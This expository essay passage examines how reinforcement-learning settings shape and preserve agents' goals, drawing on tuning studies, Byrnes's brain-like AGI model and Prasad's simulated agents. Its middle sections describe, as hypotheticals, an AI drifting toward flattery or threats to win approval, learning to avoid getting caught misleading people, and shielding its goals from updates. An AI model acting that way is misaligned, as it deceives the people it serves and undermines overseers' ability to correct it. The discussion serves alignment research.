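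The most important settings often changed with the task. The discount factor γ ranked first for BCQ on the robot and maze tasks, but on Atari the learning rate ranked first for every algorithm tested. The ranking also changed within a single domain. For ACT, an imitation method, the learning rate mattered most overall, but on some robot and maze tasks the number of actions the agent carried out before planning again mattered more. A setting that hardly mattered in one task may therefore matter in another.

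These shares can miss interactions because the team correlated each setting with the score separately. Suppose raising γ improves the score when the learning rate is low and worsens it by the same amount when the learning rate is high. Across all runs, γ's correlation with the score would be close to zero, and γ would look unimportant. A setting that works best in the middle of its range could look unimportant for the same reason.

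Omi and colleagues also found that good combinations tend to cluster. In 92% of cases, scores varied more between combinations than between repeated runs of the same combination, but among the best quarter of combinations the two kinds of variation were about equal. The team built a default for each algorithm from the middle values of its best runs in other environments. In 25 environments not used to choose the defaults, these defaults raised the typical score to 0.70, from 0.47 with a standard software library's settings. Full tuning reached 0.93, on a scale where 1 matches the agents or people who made the recordings.

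### When one setting changes the effect of another

*An Empirical Study on Hyperparameters and their Interdependence for RL Generalization* looked for interactions directly. It trained agents in one set of artificial worlds and tested them in new ones. Agents with a higher γ did better in the new worlds when random noise disturbed the worlds, while a lower γ worked better without the noise. Because the noise was part of the worlds, this result concerns an interaction between a setting and an environment rather than between two settings.

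Two further experiments varied γ and how randomly the agent acted. In CoinRun, the researchers forced agents to take some random actions in both training and testing. More randomness narrowed the range of γ that gave good scores in new levels. In a set of mazes, randomness instead improved the scores of agents with a large γ. Retuning exploration could therefore make a previously harmless value of γ harmful in one task and helpful in another. These patterns are tentative because the study is a short workshop paper.

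In *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks*, Mayor, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested PPO, which gathers experience from several copies of a game at once, then trains on each batch several times. On ten Atari games, training eight times on each batch instead of four lowered the scores, but doubling the number of copies eliminated this drop. More copies helped across all the learning rates and values of γ that the team tried, so not every pair of settings interacts strongly. They only slightly helped a different algorithm, which chooses actions from stored values.

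### Fresh training and retuning

In all these studies, researchers trained new agents under each combination of settings and measured how much reward the agents collected. The results are good evidence that the best combination depends on the task and the algorithm, and that changing one setting may require adjusting others to keep an agent competent. They don't show whether a trained agent keeps its goals when someone changes its settings. The CoinRun agents that ignored the coin would have earned full reward in a tuning study as long as the coin stayed at the end of the level.

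A new agent and a retuned one can behave differently at the same settings. With γ at 0.99, a new agent that explored enough would learn to wait for a larger, later reward, while an agent retuned from 0.88 might keep taking the smaller one. A tuning study would record only the new agent's success. Conversely, a new agent might learn nothing at a very low learning rate, while a trained agent would keep its skills because its learned values would hardly change.

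Adkins and colleagues used the average reward during learning as their main score, which also depends on how fast an agent learns. Suppose two agents improve steadily from 0 to 1 and then stay there, but the first takes a tenth of the training period and the second takes half. The first would score 0.95 and the second 0.75, even if they ended up with the same goals and the same skill. The team also compared final scores, but found them noisy because some agents collapsed partway through training.

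### Robots that evolved their settings

Doya's group studied combinations of settings partly to understand how brains find ones that work. In *Metalearning, Neuromodulation and Emotion*, Doya (1999) noted that engineers had to tune learning robots by trial and error for each task, while even simple animals adjust to new surroundings without help. He argued that if neuromodulators controlled the settings, the theory should predict an appropriate balance between their levels as well as a suitable level for each.

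Eriksson, Capi and Doya (2003), in *Evolution of meta-parameters in reinforcement learning algorithm*, used a genetic algorithm to search for workable combinations of settings. The algorithm copies the most successful candidates with small changes and repeats this over many generations. Simulated agents foraged with different learning rates and exploration temperatures. The researchers describe the successful settings as "strongly dependent on each other". These settings also helped real robots called Cyber Rodents to learn.

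Elfwing (2007), in *Embodied Evolution of Learning Ability*, extended the approach to robots that had to survive and reproduce. Several virtual agents took turns controlling each robot. An agent could reproduce only by exchanging genes with an agent in another robot, and it was more likely to succeed if it was healthy when they met. The genes included settings for learning, rules for choosing between basic behaviours according to the robot's energy level, and extra rewards to guide learning, but did not specify behaviour directly. Elfwing argues for evolving these together partly because they may influence one another.

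Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2008), in *Co-evolution of shaping rewards and meta-parameters in reinforcement learning*, evolved α, γ and the temperature along with potential shaping. They tested the method on a standard problem in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, and transferred settings and shaping evolved in simulation to a foraging robot. If γ were changed in such an agent while the shaping stayed fixed, a step towards food could become a goal in itself, because evolution selected the potentials for helping agents learn at the original γ, not for accuracy.

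An evolved combination may be just one of several that work. *Network bottlenecks and task structure control the evolution of interpretable learning rules* (2024) evolved learning rules for simulated foragers and obtained many different ones, unless the researchers restricted the agent's network or the form of the rule. The outcome was very sensitive to details of the simulation. Healthy animals with different neuromodulator levels might likewise have different combinations that work. If so, giving one animal another's level of serotonin could upset its balance without bringing it closer to an ideal.

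### Adjusting settings during learning

Animals can't wait for evolution each time their surroundings change. Schweighofer and Doya (2003), in *Meta-learning in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a rule that adjusts α, β and γ while the agent learns. It makes a small random change to a setting for a while. If recent reward is higher than usual, it moves the setting in the direction of the change, and if recent reward is lower, it moves the setting the other way. For any setting x, the rule amounts to

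x ← x + μ × (medium-term average reward − long-term average reward) × (current random change)

where μ controls the size of the adjustments. Suppose β has a random change of +0.1, the medium-term average is 1.2, the long-term average is 1.0 and μ = 0.5. The rule then raises the baseline for β by 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01. With a random change of −0.1 it would lower the baseline by the same amount.

The random changes to the three settings are independent, so over many trials the rule can isolate each setting's effect at the current values of the others. This lets it track the best combination as it changes, without a separate model of how the settings interact. But the rule tests only small changes, so it can get stuck and miss a better combination further away.

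Schweighofer and Doya tested the rule on a continuous control problem and on a simulated task with four pictures and two buttons. Each button press brought a gain or a loss and determined the next picture. The rule found suitable settings in both tasks and adjusted them when the environment changed. They suggested that brief bursts and the background level of dopamine could carry the reward signals the rule needs. The rule adds five numbers of its own that a designer still has to choose, including the periods over which it averages reward.

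Because the rule maximizes average reward, it can change an agent's goals. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a reward of 0.5 now and a reward of 1.0 after six steps, and each new choice begins as soon as the reward arrives. The small reward takes one step and yields 0.5 per step, while the large one takes seven and yields 0.14 per step. A random drop in γ makes the agent take the small reward more often, which increases its average reward, so the rule lowers γ further. If every trial instead lasted 20 steps, the large reward would yield 0.05 per step and the small one 0.025, so the rule would raise γ. The spacing of the trials would therefore make the agent patient or impatient, even if nobody retuned it.

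Rescaling reward in such an agent would also disturb its other settings. If all rewards halved, the medium-term average would fall below the long-term average for a time, whatever the settings. The rule would then move each setting in the opposite direction to its current random change, even though that change had not caused the drop. Because the changes are random, the settings would wander without a consistent direction.

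*Online Meta-learning by Parallel Algorithm Competition* (2017) comes closer to retuning than the evolution experiments, in which every generation began learning from scratch. Its method runs several learners in parallel with different settings, lets the more successful ones continue, and adjusts their settings during learning. It also separates the discounted reward that each learner maximizes from the overall goal used to decide which learners continue. An engineer could use this separation to protect learned goals by letting a learner continue only if it still chose its original goal over the likely proxies.

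## What an innate reward system holds in place

An engineer who lets a learner continue only if it keeps its original goal must be able to check what that goal is. A brain-like AI would also have an innate reward system that acts on its goals for as long as it learns. According to Steven Byrnes, this system keeps pulling the agent's desires towards whatever is rewarded. This limits how far a desire can drift, but any mistake in the reward also keeps shaping the agent's goals.

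### From a thought to an action

Byrnes describes the mechanism in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 6: Big picture of motivation*, as his own current view and not a consensus among neuroscientists. It has six steps:

1. The cortex produces a thought, such as a plan, a memory or a tune. The senses and the person's knowledge limit what it can be. Someone at a desk in Boston can imagine scuba-diving but can't think that they are doing it.
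2. Perhaps hundreds or thousands of small predictors respond to the thought. Each has learned to predict one signal from the steering subsystem, such as the one for a sweet taste. One predictor, in the striatum, estimates how good the thought is overall. This is the critic, or value function.
3. Together the predictions form a scorecard. The steering subsystem can't interpret a thought about candy or debt directly, but the entries on the scorecard are always the same, so fixed circuits can use them.
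4. The steering subsystem combines the scorecard with its own information about pain, hunger and so on. It then produces an overall verdict on the thought, which Byrnes calls valence, along with reactions such as goosebumps.
5. If the valence is positive, the thought lasts and can move muscles. If it is negative, the brain drops the thought and produces another.
6. The predictors learn from the signals that actually arrive, and the cortex learns to produce thoughts with higher valence.

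On this account, much of decision-making consists of comparing thoughts one after another. Byrnes imagines a fish swimming home to its cave and passing the turn to a reef where it often feeds. For a moment, the thought of the reef replaces the thought of the cave. If the new thought has a higher valence, it lasts and the fish turns. Otherwise, the old thought returns and the fish keeps swimming home.

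Valence differs from pleasure. In *Valence series 1: Introduction* (2023), Byrnes gives the example of someone who is cold and climbs the stairs to get a sweater. The climb isn't pleasant, but the thought of getting the sweater has positive valence because it includes being warm later. Valence resembles a value function in this respect. It also resembles reward, because pain makes it negative without any learning.

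In Byrnes's account, valence attaches to thoughts, not actions. Going to the gym may have positive valence when a person thinks of it as keeping a New Year's resolution, and negative valence when they think of the noise and smell. A test of a retuned agent could therefore give different results depending on which thought the test prompted, even if the agent's values had not changed.

The steering subsystem can either accept the critic's estimate as the valence or override it. When it accepts the estimate, the critic's training signal equals its own output, so the critic has no error to correct. An override can come from something the steering subsystem senses itself, such as pain, or from another entry on the scorecard. Byrnes uses an override to explain why rats suddenly short of sodium approach a cue for salt water they have always disliked. The critic still predicts something bad, but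 another predictor signals that salt is coming, and the steering subsystem overrides the critic because the body needs salt.

Byrnes compares the learning and steering subsystems to interlocking gears in one machine. He rejects the idea that a person's ideals come from the learning subsystem and their urges from the steering subsystem.

### The pull towards reward

As Byrnes explains in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), a brain-like AI would run two learning algorithms. One learns how the world works and finds plans, and the other adjusts desires to fit innate reward by training the critic. For example, hearing that Kampala is the capital of Uganda teaches someone a fact without changing what they want, while trying a new activity and enjoying it gives them a new desire. An engineer could set a separate learning rate for each algorithm.

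The second algorithm corrects some kinds of drift while it runs. Suppose an AI's innate reward is 1 whenever a person approves of its answer, and honest answers win approval 80% of the time. If a disturbance lowered the AI's value for honest answers from 0.8 to 0.4, another 22 honest answers would bring it back to about 0.76 at a learning rate of 0.1.

The same process can lead the AI to exploit its reward. Suppose flattering answers win approval 95% of the time, but the AI has never tried one and values them at zero. At a learning rate of 0.1, their value would pass 0.8 after about 18 flattering answers, and the AI would then prefer flattery. At a rate of 0.01, this would take about 184 answers. A lower rate delays the change but doesn't prevent it, provided the AI keeps trying flattery occasionally. A more capable AI might find that threatening people wins approval even more reliably.

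Byrnes calls this over-sculpting. The longer the algorithm runs, the more closely desires fit the reward, including the parts the designers got wrong. One small advantage, in his view, is that engineers can read the reward function and try to work out what an agent would do to maximize it. They won't foresee every strategy, just as someone who knows the rules of chess can't predict a strong program's next move.

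### What happens to desires when updating stops

If an engineer sets the learning rate for desires to zero, the AI never learns to prefer flattery. But Byrnes thinks its world model has to keep learning, because an AI that stopped learning about the world could not do anything important. The AI's desires refer to concepts in that model, and those concepts change as the model learns.

An AI's goals can drift after an engineer stops updating its critic, because the AI's concepts can still change. Suppose the critic gives a thought a value equal to how strongly it activates the AI's concept of "helping". When the updates stop, honest answers activate the concept at 0.9 and flattering ones at 0.3. The AI then reads more, meets more people and revises what it associates with helping, until honest answers activate the concept at 0.6 and flattering ones at 0.8. The AI now prefers flattery, although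 nobody changed its critic or its reward. Earlier examples of agents with learning off assumed that all learning had stopped, including changes to concepts.

Byrnes considers this the main danger of under-sculpting, his term for stopping the updates too soon. It would be most serious in situations unlike those where the AI learned its concepts. For example, an AI that wants to be helpful might consider persuading an unhappy religious fundamentalist to give up their faith. That fits some meanings of "helpful" and conflicts with others. A person would think it over and consult their social instincts. Byrnes can't say what an AI without such instincts would do. It might form a preference almost at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also replace its old concepts with better ones that carried no desire, and so become indifferent.

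He thinks people may underestimate this problem because a phrase like "human flourishing" partly just means "good". When people ask whether a strange future counts as flourishing, they consult their own innate reactions, so the concept seems to extend easily to new cases. An AI that had learned the phrase but lacked those reactions could not judge new cases this way.

Another problem with under-sculpting is that the desires an agent has when the updates stop may depend on the order of its experiences, or even on its random starting weights. Byrnes considers this problem minor by comparison.

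He connects the two dangers to two standard terms. In goal misgeneralization, motivations go wrong because the agent's desires fail to update, while in specification gaming the desires update and become worse. The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin are an example of goal misgeneralization, since more training with coins in random places largely corrected them. An engineer who saw only the faulty behaviour might not know whether more learning would fix it or make it worse.

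### Stopping some updates and not others

Machine learning engineers often stop training early, before a model begins to fit the noise in its data. This works when the pattern they want is simpler than the noise and the model learns it first. Stopping all desire updates would likewise depend on the agent forming the intended goal before it discovers the flaws in its reward.

Byrnes compares two desires an AI might learn, "don't be misleading" and "don't get caught being misleading". Both require an idea of what the other person believes, so neither is clearly simpler. He expects an AI to learn the second one first, because people react visibly when they catch someone misleading them. If so, there would be no good moment to stop the updates, since the desire would be wrong from the first one.

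Byrnes therefore looks at ways to limit only some updates. In his 2023 proposal, engineers would find a concept such as human flourishing inside the AI, edit the critic to make that concept a very strong desire, and prevent the desire from fading or being overtaken. Other desires could still change. He has since become more pessimistic about this proposal because of the problem with changing concepts. An AI that understood its situation might also limit its own updates by avoiding experiences that would change it.

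Compassion might be a natural example of selective updating. Byrnes imagines an all-powerful being that offers him a button each day, on worse terms each time. On the first day, pressing it would save 100,000 people from HIV but put a speck of dust in the eye of an alien he could never meet. By the tenth, it would get his wife a small bubble tea but destroy a planet of billions of peaceful aliens. He would press the button on the first day but refuse on the tenth, even though nobody would ever find out.

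An AI whose reward depended only on outward behaviour would have no such reason to refuse. If it gained by breaking small rules without getting caught, it would learn that breaking rules unnoticed is good, and might go on to do worse things. Byrnes argues that he is different because merely thinking about the aliens' suffering triggers negative innate reward in him.

Explaining how that reward reaches aliens is harder. According to Byrnes, circuits in the brainstem respond to human faces, voices and touch, and they train a predictor that recognizes when a person is present. The predictor keeps responding to thoughts about people who are absent, but learns only when someone is there:

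learning rate = α if the senses detect a person, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the predictor responds at 0.9 to the thought of a friend in distress. The response stays at 0.9 with the rule, but without it, each such thought in the friend's absence would count as a false alarm, and 22 of them at α = 0.1 would reduce the response to 0.09. The rule would help explain why most people don't gradually learn to cheat their absent friends.

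The circuit is a hypothesis, and Byrnes calls his account oversimplified. If it is right, the relevant learning rate is zero when no person is detected, so multiplying every learning rate in the brain by the same number would not make compassion for absent people fade. But an engineer who changed what counts as detecting a person could expose that compassion to unlearning without changing α.

### Two dilemmas and a correction

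In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes restated the problem as two dilemmas. One is whether to keep updating an AI's immediate reactions to what is good or bad, honest or dishonest. If the AI keeps learning from new labels, new technology will eventually bring it into situations where the labels no longer match what its designers meant. If it stops, its old reactions will lose their meaning as its understanding of the world changes.

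The other dilemma is whether to lock in values such as the belief that torture is bad. If developers don't lock them in, nobody can predict what the AI will want after radical changes in technology and understanding. Locking them in rules out moral progress and might also produce something that breaks when the world changes.

Byrnes describes repeatedly rejecting one approach because of one side of a dilemma and the next because of the other. He eventually concluded that a good solution could still exist, because human societies would face both dilemmas even if AGI were impossible. If he has to choose, he prefers to let reactions keep updating and leave values unlocked, as people do now. He would rely partly on the AI's own foresight to protect what it cares about.

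Byrnes's preferred AI would be a blunt, truth-seeking adviser that helps people work out how to deal with more powerful AI. It would do much of its thinking before the most disruptive technologies arrived, which would delay some of the changes that cause the dilemmas. But Byrnes thinks philosophical reasoning alone could also change the AI's concepts drastically. He expects the plan to fail but considers the alternatives worse.

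He also corrected his 2025 argument, and now thinks he overstated the connection between under-sculpting and niceness. The story of the button depends on the reward responding to the right thing, the belief that the aliens are happy. Pausing updates preserves a reaction but doesn't make it kind, and he now thinks that pausing updates alone leads to phobias and risk aversion. The rule that keeps a compassionate response at 0.9 would preserve a fear of getting caught equally well. An AI that had only the fear might wait until it had a very good plan before harming anyone.

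This weakens the case for protecting goals by lowering a learning rate. Engineers would have to give the AI the right reward first, and nobody yet knows how to write one that produces compassion.

### Shifting the valence of every thought

The mechanism also suggests what might happen if valence changed throughout the brain. *“Valence Disorders” in Mental Health & Personality* (2023) offers three hypotheses, which Byrnes calls pretty speculative. He pieced them together from reading and says he is very far from an expert on mental health.

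Byrnes suggests that a strong negative shift produces much of what doctors call depression. Suppose the valences of a person's thoughts form a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that half are positive. Lowering every valence by 2 leaves only about 2% positive. The brain then drops nearly every plan, including the plan to get out of bed. The person might still scratch a very itchy bite, and might get up by concentrating on every good reason to do so until the thought of getting up becomes barely positive. He thinks this is what people mean when they say they can do something only with great effort.

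Raising every valence by 2 would make about 98% of thoughts positive. Almost any plan that came to mind would then seem excellent, which Byrnes compares to the impulsiveness, optimism and energy of mania. He thinks the hallucinations and delusions that can accompany mania come from some other effect of the dopamine system, not from valence.

The third hypothesis is that valence is usually very positive or very negative and rarely in between. Byrnes thinks this could account for some cases of narcissistic personality disorder. A person with this pattern might see someone as perfect one month and terrible the next, and would care intensely about being admired. Byrnes says he has no idea what would cause the pattern.

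Whether such changes alter goals or only their expression depends partly on whether the critic learns from them. For example, an agent might have three plans with valences of 2, 0.5 and −1. Lowering all three valences by 1.5 leaves only the best plan positive, and lowering them by 3 leaves none. Raising them by 1.5 makes all three positive, so the agent may carry out whichever plan comes to mind first. In each case, an agent that compared all three plans before acting would still rank them in the same order. Asking a listless agent to choose between two options could therefore reveal goals that it no longer pursued.

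Extreme valence is harder to classify. Byrnes says he could have drawn it as two separate clusters or as a wider bell curve. Widening the curve multiplies every valence by the same number, which keeps their order and should make choices follow that order more strictly, as a higher β does. Pushing valences into two clusters could raise a good plan and an excellent one to nearly the same maximum, and the agent would then lose its preference between them.

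A shift that lasts could also change what the agent learns. In Byrnes's model, the same valence signal controls thoughts and trains the critic. Suppose a fault adds b to every valence. When the steering subsystem accepts the critic's estimate, the critic then sees an error of b where there should be none. If the steering subsystem instead uses a real innate reward r on a fraction p of occasions, the estimate V settles where the average error is zero:

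p(r + b − V) + (1 − p)b = 0, so V = r + b/p

The less often innate reward confirms the value of a desire, the more the fault distorts that value. Suppose an agent values a long project at 6 and a meal at 4, and innate reward confirms the meal's value every time but the project's only one time in ten. With b = −0.5, the meal's value falls to 3.5 and the project's to 1. The agent now prefers the meal, and this change in order counts as drift. With b = +0.5, the project's value rises to 11 and the meal's only to 4.5, so a general increase would favour desires that innate reward rarely confirms.

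This calculation assumes that the fault affects the training signal as well as behaviour, which nobody has shown for depression or mania. Byrnes does say in the 2025 post that people with depression may lose the desire for things they used to enjoy, and he attributes this to the algorithm that updates desires. An agent that drops a plan before acting on it also loses the chance to learn that the plan is still worthwhile.

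### How much of morality comes from culture

A commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* argues that people acquire most of their morality from culture, which would mean that innate reward holds less in place than Byrnes suggests. For most of history, almost nobody objected to slavery, although many people saw its cruelty every day. Few people now object to eating meat. Utilitarian concern for all suffering came from explicit reasoning, and the commenter thinks some people now feel it strongly because they have thought about it so much that it has entered their value functions. The commenter would trust the morality of the AI model Claude Opus more than that of a randomly chosen person.

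Byrnes replies that people absorb culture because innate drives make them want to, especially from people they admire. He argues that new moral movements still draw on innate feelings such as compassion, a sense of justice, or spite. Nobody has founded a movement about whether trees have an even or odd number of leaves, because the question stirs no such feelings. He agrees that current language models behave reasonably well, but credits this mainly to training that makes them imitate human writing. He expects brain-like AGI to lack that kind of imitation.

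Byrnes had anticipated a related objection, that language models can judge whether a strange science-fiction scenario would be good for people. He links this objection to Beren Millidge's essay *Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities* and answers that the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so those scenarios are not truly new to the models. But after reading the comment about culture, he said he might have been thinking about this part of the argument wrongly.

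The history of slavery is hard to reconcile with any strong version of the claim that innate reward keeps goals stable. Innate human drives can hardly have changed much in 300 years, yet many people came to condemn slavery, which their ancestors had accepted. Innate reward may rule out some goals, such as caring about the number of leaves on trees, but still allow very different moral views. An AI with the same drives as a person could therefore acquire goals that its designers would hate.

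Another commenter compares designing a reward to editing a baby's genes in the hope of getting another Nelson Mandela, and argues that upbringing matters too much for either to work reliably. An AI might learn to expect reward from something irrelevant. If its innate reward favoured injuries and someone got hurt each time it solved a sudoku puzzle, it could come to like sudoku. Byrnes agrees that training matters, but points out that animals usually unlearn such associations when the connection ends. A mouse that likes the smell of cheese because cheese follows it will lose interest if the cheese stops coming. He also cites identical twins, who have similar personalities whether they grow up together or in different families in the same country.

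The twin evidence covers ordinary differences between families, so it provides little evidence about the effects of changing a drive or a learning rate in an adult. The two positions also imply different effects from retuning. If agents usually unlearn associations that no longer lead to reward, their goals depend mainly on their current reward and surroundings. If some associations persist, a temporary change could have a lasting effect on those goals. Byrnes accepts that this happens in certain cases but considers them exceptions.

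A third commenter suspects that human decency comes more from fear of punishment and dependence on other people than from compassion, and that at least 1–5% of people would keep pressing the button. Byrnes agrees. He uses human kindness to show that such motives are possible, and makes no claim about how common they are.

A fourth objection is that some desires don't motivate an agent to preserve their influence. Someone who dislikes a foul-smelling passage on the way to work will happily wear a mask and keep using the passage. An AI with long-term goals might find ways to keep its dislike of misleading others from being triggered. The reaction could then survive unchanged but no longer affect what the AI does.

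Researchers also disagree about what in the brain is innate and what is learned. According to Byrnes, most evolutionary psychologists believe that the genome builds in much of what he thinks the cortex learns, including concepts of emotions. Others expect the innate part to be simpler than Byrnes does, with most emotions emerging from a few basic drives. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, expects a trained AI to store beliefs and desires together in one structure, whereas Byrnes expects two. If Wentworth is right, an engineer could not easily keep desires fixed while letting beliefs change. The essay in Asterisk supports Byrnes, but its author already favored the idea, having proposed in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specific cost functions to train different parts of the cortex.

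### How strong each drive should be

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes plans to compare his theory with the large body of research on human personality to find out how the strengths of innate drives shape adult character. He believes that people differ partly because the same innate drives are stronger in some than in others. He compares the genes that set these strengths to an AI's source code, and adult character to the trained model. Nobody yet has a detailed account of how these genes lead to adult character.

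Byrnes is most interested in two drives, sympathy and approval. What he calls Sympathy Reward is positive when a person thinks a friend is happy and negative when they think the friend is suffering. Approval Reward works the same way when the friend's feelings are about that person, and over time it produces pride and a wish to live up to a good self-image. Other drives may contribute indirectly. Byrnes thinks his own strong dislike of feeling confused led him to admire people who explain things clearly and honestly, and then to take pride in doing so himself.

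He argues that the strength of Sympathy Reward must have a workable middle range. If it is overwhelmingly strong, an AI might force constant pleasure on everyone, whatever they wanted. If it is close to zero, it has no effect. An example with three plans shows how the range arises, where k multiplies the reward from sympathy:

| Plan | Sympathy | Approval and other drives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
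| Force pleasure on everyone | 10 | −9 | 10k − 9 |
| Help people live as they choose | 4 | 3 | 4k + 3 |
| Ignore people | 0 | 5 | 5 |

When the sympathy strength k is below 0.5, the AI ignores people. Between 0.5 and 2 it helps them live as they choose, and above 2 it forces pleasure on them. Suppose a new technology raises the sympathy reward for forcing pleasure to 100. Forcing pleasure then beats helping whenever k is above 0.125, and ignoring people still beats helping whenever k is below 0.5, so helping is no longer the AI's first choice at any value of k.

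Byrnes says he doesn't know where the right range lies. Research on personality might show which drive strengths have produced kind and honest people, but it couldn't guarantee that the same strengths would work for an AI with options no person has ever had. It also mostly describes people whose genes set their drives before they learned anything. Like the tuning studies, it would provide more evidence about which goals form under a given setting than about what happens when someone changes the setting in an adult.

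## Whether goals return when settings are restored

Restoring a setting does not erase what an agent learned while the setting was different. The agent can unlearn it only through new experience. It will soon notice when an action it keeps taking is no longer rewarded, but it may never discover that an action it has stopped taking would be rewarded again.

### Why avoidance persists

Suppose an agent has a safe option that always pays 0.5 and another that pays 1.0. While a setting was altered, the agent came to value the second option at −1. The setting is now back to normal, but the stored value is still −1, so a softmax agent tries the better option with probability

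1 / (1 + e^(1.5β))

where 1.5 is the gap between the stored values. That is once in 21 choices at β = 2 and once in about 3.3 million at β = 10. At a learning rate of 0.1, the agent needs 14 tries before it prefers the better option. On average this takes 87 choices at β = 2 and 3.8 million at β = 10, and at β = 10 most of that time goes on waiting for the first try.

The opposite mistake, overvaluing an option, corrects itself quickly. An agent with β = 10 that assigns a value of 1.0 to an option that gives no reward chooses it almost every time at first. After the agent has tried the option seven times, which takes about nine choices in all, the option's stored value falls below 0.5 and the agent prefers the safe option again.

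Jerker Denrell and James March named this asymmetry the hot stove effect in 2001. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024), Denrell proved that the effect can occur without complete avoidance. In his example, payoffs average zero with a standard deviation of 1. A learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. Ten more samples shrink a first average of 1 to about 0.17, while one more shrinks a first average of −1 only to −0.67. Across many learners, the final estimates average −0.14, and 59% of them are too low.

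The bias fades as samples accumulate. It also affects learners that give each new payoff a fixed weight, such as an agent with a constant α. Denrell found that even ideal Bayesian learners, whose estimates are right on average, end up underestimating payoffs more often than overestimating them when payoffs and prior beliefs are normally distributed.

Temporarily lowering the discount factor γ can trap the rat in the same way. If the rat in the two-armed maze spends long enough at γ = 0.3, its value for the right arm falls to 3, against 4 for the near food. Once γ is back at 0.9, two trips to the right would raise that value above 4. The rat makes those two trips in about six runs on average at β = 1, but needs about 22,000 at β = 10. An engineer could shorten the wait by lowering β for a while after restoring γ, though the rat would then also try other options it had good reason to avoid.

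### Seven changes to simulated agents

In *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Prasad (2026) tested whether altered behaviour persists after its cause is removed. The agents learned by PPO in small grid worlds. Prasad made seven changes, one at a time, and named each after a psychiatric disorder, but stressed that these are analogies, not models of real patients. Only the impulsivity case alters a neuromodulatory setting, the discount factor γ. The other six add a reward or a penalty. The addiction case, for example, adds a bonus that never wears off, an idea taken from Redish's model.

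| Case | What Prasad changed | Measure | Unaltered | Four doses, mildest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | Penalty when threats are in view | Choice of a larger reward beside lava | 0.73 | 0.43, 0.20, 0.10, 0.00 |
| Post-traumatic stress | Shock on the short route to the goal | Distance from the shock | 2.20 | 2.99, 3.22, 3.88, 5.76 |
| Mania | Penalty when threats are out of view | Death rate | 0.00 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.26, 0.70 |
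| Checking | Bonus for returning to a checkpoint, halving each time | Checking rate | 0.00 | 0.00, 0.16, 0.26, 0.29 |
| Addiction | Bonus for standing on a "drug" square | Share of time on the square | 0.00 | 0.02, 0.00, 0.50, 0.76 |
| Depression | Cost for each step forward | Share of actions that are steps forward | 0.81 | 0.73, 0.71, 0.00, 0.00 |
| Impulsivity | γ lowered from 0.99 to 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 or 0.6 | Choice of a smaller, nearer reward | 0.46 | 0.61, 0.56, 1.00, 0.94 |

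Prasad chose these measures in advance, trained ten agents at each dose (30 for anxiety) and tested each agent over 40 episodes. The whole study took 1,375 runs. Prasad says every effect rises steadily with the dose, but impulsivity and addiction each fall at least once as the dose increases.

Four control groups had none of the seven changes. One was ordinary PPO and another had a novelty bonus. In the third, the critic also received six running measures of the agent's situation, such as the share of threats out of view, like the altered agents' critics. In the fourth, it received random numbers instead of those measures. None of the controls developed the altered behaviours, but how often they chose the larger reward beside lava ranged from 53% to 100%. Given that spread, the fall to 43% at the mildest anxiety dose could be chance, but the fall to zero at the highest dose is too large to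 be.

A further test showed that the anxious agents were responding to the threats themselves and not just to being penalized. When Prasad shuffled the penalties so that they were as large and frequent as before but no longer coincided with threats, the avoidance almost disappeared.

In the impulsivity case, the agent chose between a reward of 0.5 about three steps away and a reward of 1.0 about nine steps away. The rewards are six steps apart, so the threshold is γ = 0.891, as in the earlier choice between 0.5 now and 1.0 in six steps. Agents below the threshold took the near reward almost every time. The unaltered agents, with γ = 0.99, still took it 46% of the time, even though the far reward was worth nearly twice as much. Ordinary training had evidently not given all of them a firm preference for the far reward.

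Most of the altered agents had the change from the start of training. Prasad also took agents that had first trained normally, switched on each change, and trained them for a further quarter of the original training time. All seven behaviours appeared, and four of them, including impulsivity, came close to full strength. The other three needed half the original training time to get that close.

Lowering γ could also hide the effect of another change. Agents with the mania penalty died in lava in 70–82% of episodes, but none died when Prasad also lowered γ to 0.8 or 0.6. Prasad attributes this to the several deliberate steps needed to reach the lava, which a short-sighted agent would not take. An engineer who tested such an agent only at a low γ would see nothing wrong with its reward.

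### Which behaviours wore off

Prasad then restored the original settings in the most severely altered agents and continued training them. For comparison, other copies kept the altered settings and trained for just as long. Each result is an average over five agents.

| Case | Measure | Change kept | Change removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mania | Death rate | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Checking | Checking rate | 0.23 | 0.00 |
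| Addiction | Time on the drug square | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| Depression | Steps forward | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Anxiety | Choice of the larger reward beside lava | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Post-traumatic stress | Use of the short route | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Impulsivity | Choice of the far reward | 0.11 | 0.00 |

Mania, checking and addiction disappeared because these agents kept going to the lava, the checkpoint and the drug square, where they experienced the new rewards and adjusted. The anxious and traumatized agents stayed away from the places they had learned to avoid. Their safe routes still brought some reward, and they rarely had experiences that would have shown them the danger was gone. Nothing in the code made one group more resistant to change than the other.

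The averages of 0.20 for anxiety and post-traumatic stress have 95% intervals of ±0.39, as would happen if one agent in five recovered completely and the other four not at all. The interval for the depressed agents was only ±0.03, so all five had begun to move a little but remained far below the 0.81 of unaltered agents.

Restoring the discount factor γ from 0.6 to 0.99 did not return any of the five agents to the far reward. Many unaltered agents also took the near reward, so some of this could be chance, but if each restored agent had a 46% chance of settling on the near reward, all five would do so only about 2% of the time. This is the most direct evidence so far that an agent can keep short-sighted preferences after its discount factor returns to normal. The experiment covered only one task and one length of extra training, and the agents might have recovered with more training.

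Prasad next tried a treatment modelled on exposure therapy for the two avoidance cases. Rewarding the agents for taking the feared route failed because they never took it. Prasad instead penalized the safe route and gradually reduced the penalty to zero. In a final test without the penalty, the anxious agents chose the larger reward beside lava 93% of the time, and the traumatized agents used the short route 90% of the time. The intervals match those expected if 14 of 15 anxious agents and 9 of 10 traumatized ones recovered completely.

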